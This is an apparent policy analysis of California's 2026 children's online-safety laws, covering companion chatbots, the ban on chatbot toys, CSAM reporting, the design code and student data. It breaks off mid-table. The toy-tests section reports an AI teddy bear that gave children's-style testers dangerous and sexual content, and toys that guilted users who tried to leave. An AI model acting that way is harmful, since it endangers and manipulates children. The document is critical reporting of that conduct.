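Few conversations involve a crisis, so even accurate software can produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a service has a million users under 18 in a week, the same share are at risk, and its software catches 90% of them. It would correctly flag 1,350 users, and the number of false alarms would depend on how often it wrongly flagged the other 998,500.

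| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

At a 1% error rate, about seven out of eight alerts would needlessly frighten a family, since the teenager might have been writing a short story or asking about a friend. The true share could be higher, because only some people who show explicit signs are in imminent danger.

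Operators can reduce the errors by having people check the flags. OpenAI has done this since it introduced parental controls in September 2025, when it said that a small trained team would review signs of acute distress before the company alerted a parent. The company accepted that some alerts would be mistaken and judged that better than not alerting parents at all. But human review also means that strangers read a child's private messages, and it may delay the response to an urgent case.

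Showing a hotline link to someone who doesn't need it does far less harm than sending a parent a false alert. Operators therefore have good reason to show the link freely and alert parents only in the clearest cases, which the act allows.

### Alerts to the wrong parent

A parent is best placed to help most children in danger, but sometimes the parent is the cause of the danger. A boy might tell a chatbot that he wants to die because his father beats him, or because his family has found out that he is gay.

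The act excuses the operator from alerting a parent when the alert would risk "a threat of serious harm to the child". But the operator has to judge that risk from the conversation, and a child may not have mentioned a parent's violence. The exception also doesn't apply to the later duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm, which depends only on whether notice is practicable. An operator that knows about abuse at home would have to argue that notifying the abuser isn't practicable, which strains the meaning of the word, although a court would probably want to accept the argument.

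A child with a linked account must also be told in advance that the operator may notify a parent. The warning is fair to the child, who could otherwise confide in the chatbot and later feel betrayed, but it will lead some children to say nothing, or to confide in a competitor's chatbot under a false age. The act also leaves parents free to request a child's personal information under the state's privacy law, and that could include the conversations.

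The act seems to compromise by letting operators choose between alerting parents and referring a child to a crisis line. An operator can protect children from dangerous parents by never alerting any parents, but it can also skip alerts because they're expensive and awkward. If a girl in crisis then ignored the 988 button, her family would not be told. The act would be stronger if it required operators to record why they chose one option over the other.

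### Audits, lawsuits and a gap in 2027

Operators must have their chatbots independently audited by 1 January 2029, or before release if a chatbot comes out later, and every two years after that. They also need an audit before a major update if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with gross revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption will probably cover most specialist companion apps but not the largest AI companies.

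The signed act contains two versions of the audit section, and the second applies if AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the Secretary of State chaptered that law on 9 September, so the second version should apply. The second version omits the first's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. Summaries that mention perjury describe the first version.

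AB 1405's own independence rules bind only registered auditors, and the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register. A company could therefore hire an unregistered firm in 2028 to meet the first deadline. The audit would still have to come from an "independent third-party auditor", which the second version doesn't explain.

The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can obtain the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

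Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children can sue for their actual losses and legal fees if a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or chatbot behavior causes them actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family can't sue under the act over a missing risk assessment or the sale of a child's data, but it may be able to sue over an illegal advertisement during a chat, because the list of 14 behaviors requires operators to take reasonable measures against such ads.

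The act's damages are small compared with AB 2's, because the act neither triples them nor sets a fixed sum. The legal fees may matter more, since a losing operator could have to pay them. A lawyer who would turn down a $20,000 social media case might therefore take a chatbot case of the same size. The child must still prove that the violation caused the harm, which is the question that divides the Raines and OpenAI.

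The starting dates leave a gap.

| Date | What changes for companion chatbots |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must check ages or treat all users as children; SB 243's three extra duties toward known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis rules, time limits, parental controls and advertising rules begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadlines for the attorney general's complaint system and for operators' first tests of whether families can find the controls |
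| 1 January 2029 | First audits are due from large operators |
| 1 January 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors in January 2027, but their replacements don't take effect until July. During those six months, neither act will require break reminders for children or measures against sexually explicit images. An operator that chooses to treat all users as children in January can also argue that it has no protections to apply yet, because the sections describing them aren't in force. The gap looks like a drafting mistake. Large companies are unlikely to remove features they'll need again in July, and the suicide protocol and the general rule against posing as human remain in force throughout. SB 243's right to sue over those two duties also continues, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

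### The moratorium on chatbot toys

The signed text of *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, holding one for sale, or offering one to a retailer. The law defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. The ban begins on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

The Senate first passed a ban on chatbot toys for anyone under 18, according to *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The lower age lets companies sell robots to older teenagers and adults. Companies still can't avoid the ban by labeling a talking teddy bear "16+", because a product designed for younger children's play is a toy regardless of its label.

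The ban has no list of exceptions of its own. It depends on the same definition of a companion chatbot as Adam's Law, which produces these results:

| Product | Under SB 867 |
|---|---|
| Plush bear that holds open-ended conversations and acts as a friend | Banned |
| Doll that plays 50 recorded phrases | Legal, because its replies don't adapt |
| Smart speaker that plays music and answers factual questions | Legal if it doesn't build a relationship; usually not a toy either |
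| Video game character that talks only about the game | Legal |
| Chatbot app on a child's tablet | Legal, but Adam's Law applies |
| Chatbot bear that a family already owns | Legal to keep, but not to sell |

A toy robot that teaches spelling is harder to classify. One that only corrects words doesn't meet a child's social needs, but one that also remembers her name, asks about her day and tells her it missed her probably does. Manufacturers that want to keep selling these toys have a reason to remove those features.

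SB 867 relies on SB 243's right to sue, so a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees. A parent who bought a banned toy might claim the purchase price as the injury.

### The toy tests

The case for the ban rests mainly on product tests. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says researchers found that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. The best-known tests come from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes an annual report on unsafe toys. In November 2025, it reported on several AI toys that its staff had questioned much as a child might.

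The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up others the testers hadn't mentioned. Some toys acted dismayed when the tester tried to leave. The safeguards tended to fail in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, so the one-hour limit in Adam's Law wouldn't have prevented many of the failures.

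After the report, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy withdrew the bear, announced a safety review and put it back on sale within weeks.

In these tests, adults who were looking for problems tried a few products. The results show that toys on sale could behave this way, but not how often a four-year-old would hear such things. That may be enough to justify caution, since a small child can't recognize a bad answer and talking toys aren't a necessity. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, relies in part on the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. His case supports rules for chatbots generally, but it is weaker evidence for restricting toys, because he was using an app.

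Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) calls the ban overly broad and argues that it would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. The first objection has some force, because SB 867 treats a carefully tested toy the same as Kumma, and a manufacturer can't get an exemption by proving that its product is safe. A child who struggles to talk with other children might benefit from practicing with a patient robot. But a safety exception would need a standard for what counts as safe, and California doesn't have one for toys.

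Padilla's office says the four-year ban will allow time to develop safety regulations, but SB 867 doesn't require any agency to write them, fund research or report back before the ban expires. If the Legislature does nothing, chatbot toys can return to California's shops on 1 January 2031. The time limits and crisis protocols in Adam's Law would then apply to the toys' operators, but that law was written for children who can read a notice on a screen.

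## Child sexual abuse material and AI-generated images

Two of the 13 laws deal with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AB 1946, by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Maggy Krell, governs how social media platforms handle reports of CSAM. SB 1276, by Senator Susan Rubio, extends a crime to people who stream or download CSAM and broadens the types of abuse that teachers, doctors and others must report.

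News accounts of the signing tend to mention only one of the two laws, AB 1946 and SB 1276. CalMatters describes a law that expands companies' responsibilities, which is AB 1946. Xinhua lists a law on altered or AI-generated material, which fits SB 1276, although AB 1946 also covers such images. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The rules before 2027

Federal law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946* (2026) notes, federal law doesn't require services to search for it, though many do. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. They must do so within 48 hours of a request from the person shown or someone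 acting for them.

California already had its own law, AB 1394, which Wicks wrote in 2023 and which took effect in 2025. It required platforms to let people report CSAM in which they appeared, to block that material and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The committee found no sign that anyone had challenged the law in court.

AB 1394 normally gave platforms 30 days to block a reported image. The California District Attorneys Association misread the bill when it told the committee that companies could leave an image up for at least four months. The four-month period was part of a separate rule on when a platform is considered to know about commercial sexual exploitation.

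### What happens after a report

The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026), speeds up most of the process and opens it to more people.

| | AB 1394 | AB 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | The person depicted | Any user who lives in California |
| Time to block the image | 30 days | 48 hours |
| Time to confirm the report in writing | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to give a final decision | 30 days | 7 days |
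| Limit if the delay is beyond the platform's control | 60 days | 10 days |
| Review by a person | Not required | Required if the image matches no known CSAM and the platform hasn't blocked it |
| Who can claim damages | The person depicted, if they made the report | The person depicted, whoever made the report |
| Penalties that public prosecutors can seek | None | Up to $250,000 a day |

Suppose a classmate uses an AI tool to make a fake nude image of a 15-year-old girl in California and posts it. Her friend reports it at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The platform can't insist on any particular detail, such as a link, if the report lets it find the post. If the platform has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the image is CSAM, it must permanently block the image by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and it must also make reasonable efforts to remove copies.

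By Thursday morning, the platform must give the friend written confirmation of what it has done, including whether software compared the image with known CSAM and whether a person looked at it. By the following Monday, it must tell the friend its final decision: the image was CSAM and is now blocked, it wasn't CSAM, or it wasn't on the platform. The girl gets no notice unless she also reports the image, but she can still sue if the platform breaks the rules.

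The platform may not know how old she is. An earlier version of the bill covered anyone who "reasonably appears to be" a minor, but lawmakers removed those words. The signed text requires that an identifiable person in an intimate image actually be a minor. The "reasonable basis" test should still protect her, particularly if her friend's report gives her age.

Industry groups complained that the bill would let people without accounts report material. The signed text opens its reporting process only to users, so a father without an account would have to ask someone who has one, or use the federal process on his daughter's behalf.

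The reporting route also covers direct messages, except end-to-end encrypted ones. A court would probably expect the platform to remove material from direct messages too, because the 48-hour rule refers to material "viewable on the social media platform". However, the act defines "block" as removing material from public view, which makes little sense for a private message.

### How software recognizes known images

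Platforms find most copies with a hash, a short code that software calculates from an image to identify it, like a fingerprint. NCMEC and other organizations keep lists of hashes for images that people have already identified as CSAM. A platform calculates the hash of each new upload and compares it with the list, so it doesn't need to keep the abusive images.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead calculate a code from the pattern of light and dark across the picture. Resizing or compressing the picture changes that code only slightly, and the software reports a match if two codes are close enough. Software can do the same with individual frames of a video.

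None of this works on a new image. The fake image of the girl in Bakersfield isn't on any list, so the software finds no match. Once a reviewer identifies it, a platform can add its hash to a list and catch later copies, but the classmate could generate another version with a different pose and background in seconds. Other software can estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, but it misses some abusive images and flags some harmless ones.

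AB 1946 addresses this gap by requiring a person to review reported images that have no match and are still up. That helps only after someone reports an image, and a new image that circulates among people who want to see it may never be reported.

### How much AI-generated material there is

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure greatly overstates the growth in offending. More than 1.1 million of that year's reports came from Amazon, which had found possible CSAM in AI training data, and those reports contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1276* (2026).

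A better measure is the 182,000 reports in 2025 that involved offenders who had, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. That number still rises when companies search more thoroughly, as well as when there is more offending. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims of such material since 2023.

The same caution applies to comparisons between platforms, because a service with few reports may have little CSAM or may not be looking for it. Snapchat, TikTok, X, WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook each accounted for more than 500,000 CSAM reports of all kinds in 2025.

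### Penalties, damages and audits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $250,000 a day from a platform that has no working reporting channel, skips a required human review or fails to block an image in time. The platform avoids the penalty if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that the cause was beyond its control, such as an outside hosting failure it couldn't have guarded against.

The penalty for a late notice is lower at first, up to $75,000, and can then reach $250,000 a day. Prosecutors can't seek these penalties when the victim or someone acting for the victim made the report. Lawmakers may have reasoned that these victims can sue over late notices themselves.

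A victim can recover her actual losses, her legal fees and up to $250,000 per violation. She has to prove that the platform broke the rules but, unlike a claimant under AB 2, doesn't have to prove that it was careless. If the platform still hasn't met its duties 60 days after the report, the law presumes that it owes damages.

The maximum falls to $125,000 if the platform blocks the image before being sued. It falls to $75,000 for some violations if the platform uses Take It Down, an NCMEC service that shares the hashes of sexual images of minors and is separate from the federal act of the same name. To qualify, the platform must update its list of hashes and remove matches on a 36-hour schedule. It must also confirm reports within 36 hours, so a platform that wants the lower maximum still has to meet AB 1394's deadline for confirmations.

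Damages are much larger, between $1 million and $4 million per act, when a platform knowingly helps someone exploit a child commercially, for example through sex trafficking. AB 1394 treated a platform as acting knowingly once a victim had reported CSAM for four consecutive months. Under AB 1946, a single valid report is enough if the material first appeared after 1 January 2025.

Any large platform will receive such a report almost immediately, so in practice the law will presume they all know. A claimant must still prove that a design or feature was a substantial factor in the exploitation. The platform has a complete defense if it audits its features at least twice a year, acts on each audit within 30 days and gives copies to its board. AB 1946 adds a requirement that the platform send the audits to the attorney general, who must keep them confidential.

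### What SB 1276 adds

SB 1276 expands the California crime of sexual exploitation of a child. Until now the offense has covered people who knowingly develop, duplicate, print or exchange CSAM. According to CalMatters' *SB 1276* (2026), it will also cover people who knowingly download, stream or access it. The main target is livestreamed abuse, which a viewer can watch without saving a file. A first offense carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,000, and a repeat offense carries a state prison sentence.

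The offense already included AI-generated material before SB 1276, under laws from 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that before those laws, prosecutors couldn't bring a case over AI-generated images unless they could prove the images showed a real person.

California requires nearly 50 categories of people, including teachers, doctors and coaches, to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The new AI provision in SB 1276 adds altered and AI-generated images to the definition of sexual exploitation that they must report. They don't need to know who made the image or which child it shows.

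The two laws would treat the Bakersfield case differently depending on the image. AB 1946 counts an image of a topless teenage girl as CSAM, while SB 1276's definition of sexual conduct requires more. The offense also exempts minors who only viewed the material, but not the classmate who made and shared the image. So if the image meets SB 1276's definition, a teacher who learns of it would have to report a case in which the suspect is also a child.

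### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if the state orders the search, a court may treat it as the government's own. The defendant could then ask the court to exclude the images from trial, and if the court agreed, an offender could avoid conviction.

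The version of AB 1946 that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June would have required platforms to compare every reported item with known hashes. Committee staff warned that a state order to match or inspect reported material without a warrant could raise this problem. The Legislature then removed the requirement, as the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1946* (2026) show. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes the requirement.

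Some risk remains, because the state still requires a person to review certain reported images. The platform has a good answer when a user who received an image hands it over, since a private person has already seen it. Its answer is weaker for copies of the image, because finding them may require scanning posts and messages that nobody has complained about. The act requires only "reasonable efforts", as AB 1394 did, and the federal act has a similar rule for identical copies.

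The lower limit on damages could also lead courts to treat platforms' scans as government searches. It rewards scanning without requiring it, but the Supreme Court held in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) that strong government encouragement can be enough to make a private search the government's own.

Human review can help prosecutors too. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported email attachments because their hashes matched known CSAM, but no employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open them. If a Google employee had viewed the images first, police could have viewed the same images without a warrant.

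### Images of children who don't exist

The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment doesn't protect CSAM, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" images that involved no real child. States can still ban such images if they are obscene, a narrower category that the First Amendment doesn't protect either.

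| Image | AB 1946 | The crime in SB 1276 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of real abuse | Covered | Covered |
| AI-generated image of a real, identifiable child | Covered if it is intimate and realistic | Covered if it shows sexual conduct |
| Realistic image of an invented child | Covered if it shows sexually explicit conduct | Probably not covered, because it must depict "a person under 18" |
| Real image of an adult who looks young | Not covered | Not covered |

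Bans on AI-generated sexual images of real children are on fairly firm legal ground. In *Ashcroft* the court did not rule on composites made from innocent pictures of real children, but it observed that they "implicate the interests of real children". The Senate committee's staff knew of no ruling directly on AI-generated sexual images of an identifiable child, but found it hard to imagine a court protecting them.

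California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, a group of defense lawyers, disagreed, arguing that SB 1276 violates the First Amendment because making an AI image needn't victimize any child. It cited *People v. Gerber* (2011), in which a California appeals court held that pasting a child's head onto pictures of naked women wasn't enough to convict someone of possessing CSAM. The group's argument is strongest for images of invented children, but the group itself reads SB 1276 as requiring the depiction of an actual person. A girl is a victim when her classmates pass around a fake sexual image of her.

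Part of AB 1946 is more constitutionally doubtful. By removing the phrase "reasonably appears to be", the Legislature excluded images of adults who merely look young. But the act uses the federal definition of child pornography, which includes computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. It can therefore require a platform to remove a realistic image of an invented child even if the image isn't obscene and may be protected under *Ashcroft*.

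Supporters of the 2024 laws answered that even these images have victims. Marc Berman, who wrote one of those laws, said that the AI systems that make the images were trained on thousands of images of real abuse (Assemblymember Berman's office, 2024). Amazon's reports show that possible CSAM gets into training data. That doesn't prove a particular image depends on it, since a system might combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from legal pornography.

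### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. AB 1946 exempts messaging services that use it, along with the encrypted parts of larger platforms. If the classmate sends the fake image over an encrypted chat, the act does not require the service to accept a report, block the image or look for copies.

The exemption makes sense for searches, because a company can't scan messages it can't read without weakening the encryption for everyone. But it is broader than necessary for reports, because a recipient can already see the image and could forward it to the company without affecting anyone else's privacy. WhatsApp encrypts its messages and still made more than 500,000 reports to NCMEC in 2025, so encryption doesn't stop a company from acting on what it learns in other ways. The exemption also gives companies a reason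 to encrypt more messages, since the act's deadlines and penalties wouldn't apply to them.

### False reports

AB 1394 limited false reports by accepting reports only from people who said they were in the image. AB 1946 lets any Californian user report any image. This will help children who don't know that pictures of them are circulating, but it will also make it easier to target someone else's lawful posts. A user is supposed to have a reasonable belief that the material is CSAM, but the act sets no penalty for lying.

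A wrongly accused user has little protection. The act requires human review only if the material is still up, so a platform can block a reported post automatically without anyone looking at it. The platform must tell the person who complained what it decided, but it doesn't have to notify the person who posted the image or offer them an appeal. Leaving up real CSAM can cost a platform $250,000 a day, while the act sets no penalty for removing a family's beach photograph by mistake. A cautious company will remove the photograph, and whether the family can get it back will depend on the company's own appeals process.

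## Children's data, product design and technology in schools

Two of the laws on data and schools apply directly to companies. AB 2246 covers most commercial websites and apps that children are likely to use, and AB 1159 covers companies that supply software for education. AB 302 and SB 1128 place duties on school districts, and AB 2071 gives a task to the state Department of Education.

Xinhua's list of the package mentions student data without giving a bill number, almost certainly in reference to AB 1159. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) is dated 10 September, the day of the ceremony. The chapter numbers also fit, because the Secretary of State appears to have numbered the package in bill order. AB 302 is Chapter 181 and AB 1709 is Chapter 183, which leaves Chapter 182 for a bill numbered between them. Including AB 302, which accounts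 of the signing tend to omit, brings the total to 13.

### The 2022 design code in court

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which drew on a similar British law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246* (2026). The act required companies to write a "data protection impact assessment" before launching a service that children were likely to use. They had to consider several risks, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and then make a plan with deadlines for reducing them. The attorney general could demand a copy of the assessment.

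The act also barred companies from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It required companies to use high privacy settings by default and to enforce their own published rules.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. In September 2023, before the act was due to take effect, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal district court in San Jose blocked all of it under the First Amendment.

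The Ninth Circuit upheld only part of that order in August 2024. It objected to the impact assessments because they made companies give an opinion on which lawful content might harm children and then limit children's exposure to it. A health website, for example, might have had to assess its own articles on eating disorders. The court sent the rest of the act back to Freeman because she hadn't considered the full range of situations the act covers, which the Supreme Court requires before a judge blocks an entire law.

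Freeman blocked the whole act again in March 2025. This time she focused on its definition of covered services, which she found depended partly on the services' content.

The Ninth Circuit again upheld part of the order in March 2026. According to Ungovr's *California*, a guide to the state's online age laws, the court left the block on impact assessments in place and found the rules on data use and "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make) too vague. But it lifted the block on the definition of covered services and on the duty to estimate ages, and told Freeman to reconsider which parts of the act could survive without the others.

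Wicks rewrote AB 2246 soon afterward. The versions on CalMatters show that the bill began as a minor change to cannabis law and then became a proposal for a report on social media safety. By 6 April it was a new design code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026) describes the April text as a copy of parts of the 2022 act, "removing provisions found unconstitutional by federal courts". The signed act also repeals the 2022 act and adds two provisions that were not in the April text, a duty to prevent harm and a rule on contracts.

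### Which businesses AB 2246 covers

According to *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*, a guide by the law firm Orrick, AB 2246 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to "businesses" as California's consumer privacy act defines them. These are for-profit companies that operate in California and meet at least one of three tests: having annual revenue above about $26.6 million (adjusted for inflation), handling the data of at least 100,000 people or households in certain ways, or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. AB 2246 doesn't cover public schools or most nonprofits.

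The company's service must also be "likely to be accessed by children", meaning people under 18. The signed text lists six indicators:

- The service is directed to children under the federal children's privacy law.
- Reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
- It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- It is substantially similar to a service that many children routinely use.
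- It has elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities who appeal to them.
- The company's own research shows that children make up a significant part of its audience.

The act doesn't specify how many indicators a service must meet or what number of children is "significant". A music service or an online shop popular with teenagers could easily be covered, while a payroll website almost certainly isn't. The act exempts internet access services, telecommunications services, and the delivery or use of a physical product.

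### The four harms

A covered business must take "reasonable steps" to prevent four kinds of harm to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law already protects
- discrimination that is already illegal

Adam's Law uses a similar list for chatbots but requires a written assessment of the risks. AB 2246 doesn't, so a company can decide privately what steps are reasonable. Leaving out the assessment avoids the requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked, but prosecutors then have no ready-made document to request when they suspect a problem.

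Under the act, the duty doesn't require a business to monitor, screen or remove posts, restrict lawful speech, or rank content in a particular way. The duty therefore applies most clearly to features that can cause harm regardless of what people post. A map that shows a 12-year-old's location to strangers creates a foreseeable physical risk, and a game that lets her spend $800 in an afternoon without a confirmation screen creates a financial one.

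Psychological harm is harder to separate from content. If a prosecutor blames an app for a girl's depression, the company will reply that other people's posts caused it and that the act doesn't require the company to remove them. The prosecutor would have to show that a feature such as constant late-night alerts caused her depression. Families who sue over ranked feeds under AB 2 face a similar problem.

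### Limits on collecting and using data

AB 2246 lets a business collect the information it needs to provide the service that a child is "actively and knowingly" using. The business can't collect, sell, share or keep anything more, apart from exceptions for matters such as court orders and emergencies. But it can refuse to serve a child who won't provide the necessary information, so CalMatters slightly overstates the act's effect when it says the act prevents businesses from collecting children's data as a condition of using their services.

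An imaginary drawing app for ten-year-olds shows how the rules would work.

| What the app does | Under AB 2246 |
|---|---|
| Asks for an email address to recover saved drawings | Legal if recovery needs it |
| Demands access to the phone's contacts before a child can draw | Illegal, because drawing doesn't need them |
| Collects precise location for a map of nearby art classes that the child asked for | Legal while the map needs it, if the app displays an obvious sign |
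| Uses the recovery address to advertise another company's toys | Illegal, because the app collected it for a different purpose |
| Hides the "keep private" button in small gray type | Probably illegal, as a dark pattern that weakens privacy |
| Lets a father see what his daughter draws | Legal if the app clearly tells her when he is watching |

The act also restricts profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behavior. A business can't profile a child by default unless it has appropriate safeguards and can show that the profiling is necessary for the service the child is using or for the child's safety, privacy or education. The April text banned default profiling outright, which could have stopped a company from using a girl's viewing history to limit the dieting videos she saw. The safety exception now permits this for a 17-year-old,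 but AB 1709 may still prevent it for users under 16.

This rule may affect ranked feeds for 16- and 17-year-olds too, because those feeds predict what a user will want to watch. A company whose video app is built around recommendations can argue that the feed is the service. A company that adds a page of suggested clips to a messaging app would have a weaker case, and might have to leave that page off until the teenager turns it on. The provision that the act won't dictate rankings doesn't help the company, because it is in the section on harms and limits only that section.

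The April text barred a business from *using* age-check data for another purpose, but a late change, which seems to be a mistake, means the signed text bars *retaining* the data for another purpose. A separate rule stops a business from reusing a child's data, so the change matters mostly for adults who prove their age. A court could reasonably hold that the signed text still bars reuse, because a business must retain data, at least briefly, to use it.

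### How the new text answers the rulings

| Part of the 2022 act | What the courts did | AB 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments covering harmful content | Blocked them in 2023; the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024 and 2026 | Drops them |
| Limits on data use, which relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" | Found them too vague in 2026 | Keeps limits on collection and reuse but removes both phrases |
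| Ban on dark patterns, including ones that led children to "materially detrimental" acts | Found it too vague in 2026 | Keeps the ban only where the design obtains extra data or weakens privacy |
| Duty to enforce a company's own published rules | Freeman blocked it along with the rest of the act | Drops it |
| Definition of "likely to be accessed by children" | Freeman blocked it in 2025; the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in 2026 | Keeps the six indicators |
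| Duty to estimate ages or protect every user as a child | The Ninth Circuit lifted the block in 2026 | Keeps it and links it to the device's age signal |

These changes closely address the 2026 ruling. The act no longer requires companies to write opinions about content, and a rule against collecting unnecessary data is easier to follow than one against harming a child's well-being.

The definition of covered services carries the most legal risk. Three of its six indicators concern who uses a service, and the other three concern the service's content or advertising. The Ninth Circuit lifted Freeman's order but did not settle every future challenge to the definition, so companies could challenge it again with better evidence. If they persuaded a court that the definition singles out services for what they publish, California would have to meet a much stricter constitutional test. Removing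 the indicators about cartoons and advertising would have made the act easier to defend, but it would also have left out some new children's services that don't yet have audience figures.

The duty to prevent harm also uses vague terms. A "reasonable child" could be six or 17, and the act doesn't say which age a company should consider. It doesn't define "severe" harm or a "high level of privacy" either. The state has a good reply, which is that courts routinely apply words like "reasonable" in negligence cases, but judges tend to demand more precision when a law affects speech. The attorney general may write regulations to clarify the act but doesn't have to.

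The repeal of the 2022 act will probably end most of the existing case, since courts seldom rule on repealed laws. NetChoice can still challenge the new law, AB 2246. If it wins on a single provision, the law's severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

### Enforcement and contracts

The attorney general and local public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. These maximums are twice those in the 2022 act, which only the attorney general could enforce. A game company that negligently collected the contacts of 20,000 children could owe up to $100 million. The 2022 act gave companies that mostly complied 90 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, but AB 2246 does not.

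Families can't sue under AB 2246, and the act also bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private suit under "any other law". A child who sues for negligence under AB 2 would therefore struggle to use a breach of AB 2246 as proof that the company was careless, and would have to prove that independently.

But the rule on contracts could help her by letting her cancel any part of a contract that she or a parent entered into "as a result of a design feature" of a covered service. California already lets minors back out of most contracts they make themselves, so the main change is to contracts made by parents. If a countdown timer pressured a mother into buying a yearly game subscription, her son could cancel it.

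The rule expressly includes terms of service, which often require users to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. A child might use the rule to cancel that requirement and bring a claim under AB 2 before a jury. The company would answer that she agreed to the terms because she wanted the app, not because of a design feature. The act doesn't define "design feature", and on a very broad reading an ordinary sign-up button would count. A court is more likely to look for a feature that influenced her decision to agree.

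### Student data under AB 1159

California already protected data about pupils from preschool to 12th grade. AB 1159, written by Assemblymember Dawn Addis, extends those protections to millions of college students from 1 July 2027, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill. Addis wrote it partly because college students usually can't refuse the software their courses require.

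The law covers companies that built or sold a product for education and know that people use it that way, including publishers of digital course books. The duties fall on the companies, not on schools or teachers. The law would cover an essay-grading system that a university buys, but probably not a general chatbot that a student chooses to use for homework, unless its maker also sold it for education. The college rules also protect adults, unlike AB 2246, which stops at 18.

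Companies may not use identifiable student data to train generative AI or build AI systems. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calls this the most permanent use of the data, because what a model learns from a student's work is hard to remove. That is broadly right, since the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without that work.

How much the rule protects students will depend on what counts as "identifiable". Removing a student's name from a quiz score may be enough to make it anonymous, but an essay about her parents' journey from El Salvador could still identify her. A company that wants to train on essays would therefore need to do much more than remove names.

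AB 1159 also sharply limits how these companies collect, use, keep or share information about a student's reproductive or sexual health, immigration status, sexual orientation or gender identity. A tutoring service might learn any of these without asking, from a personal essay or a message to a tutor.

Students can sue companies that break the rules, and a parent or guardian can sue for them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues that public enforcement alone had failed, because the protections for younger pupils had led to only one public enforcement action in a decade. That figure doesn't show how many violations officials missed, but it suggests that companies had little reason to fear a case. AB 2246, by contrast, leaves enforcement to public prosecutors. A 16-year-old can therefore sue a company that misuses her data through a math program at school, but not one that misuses it through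 a puzzle game she plays at home.

### What schools must do

| Law | Who must act | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
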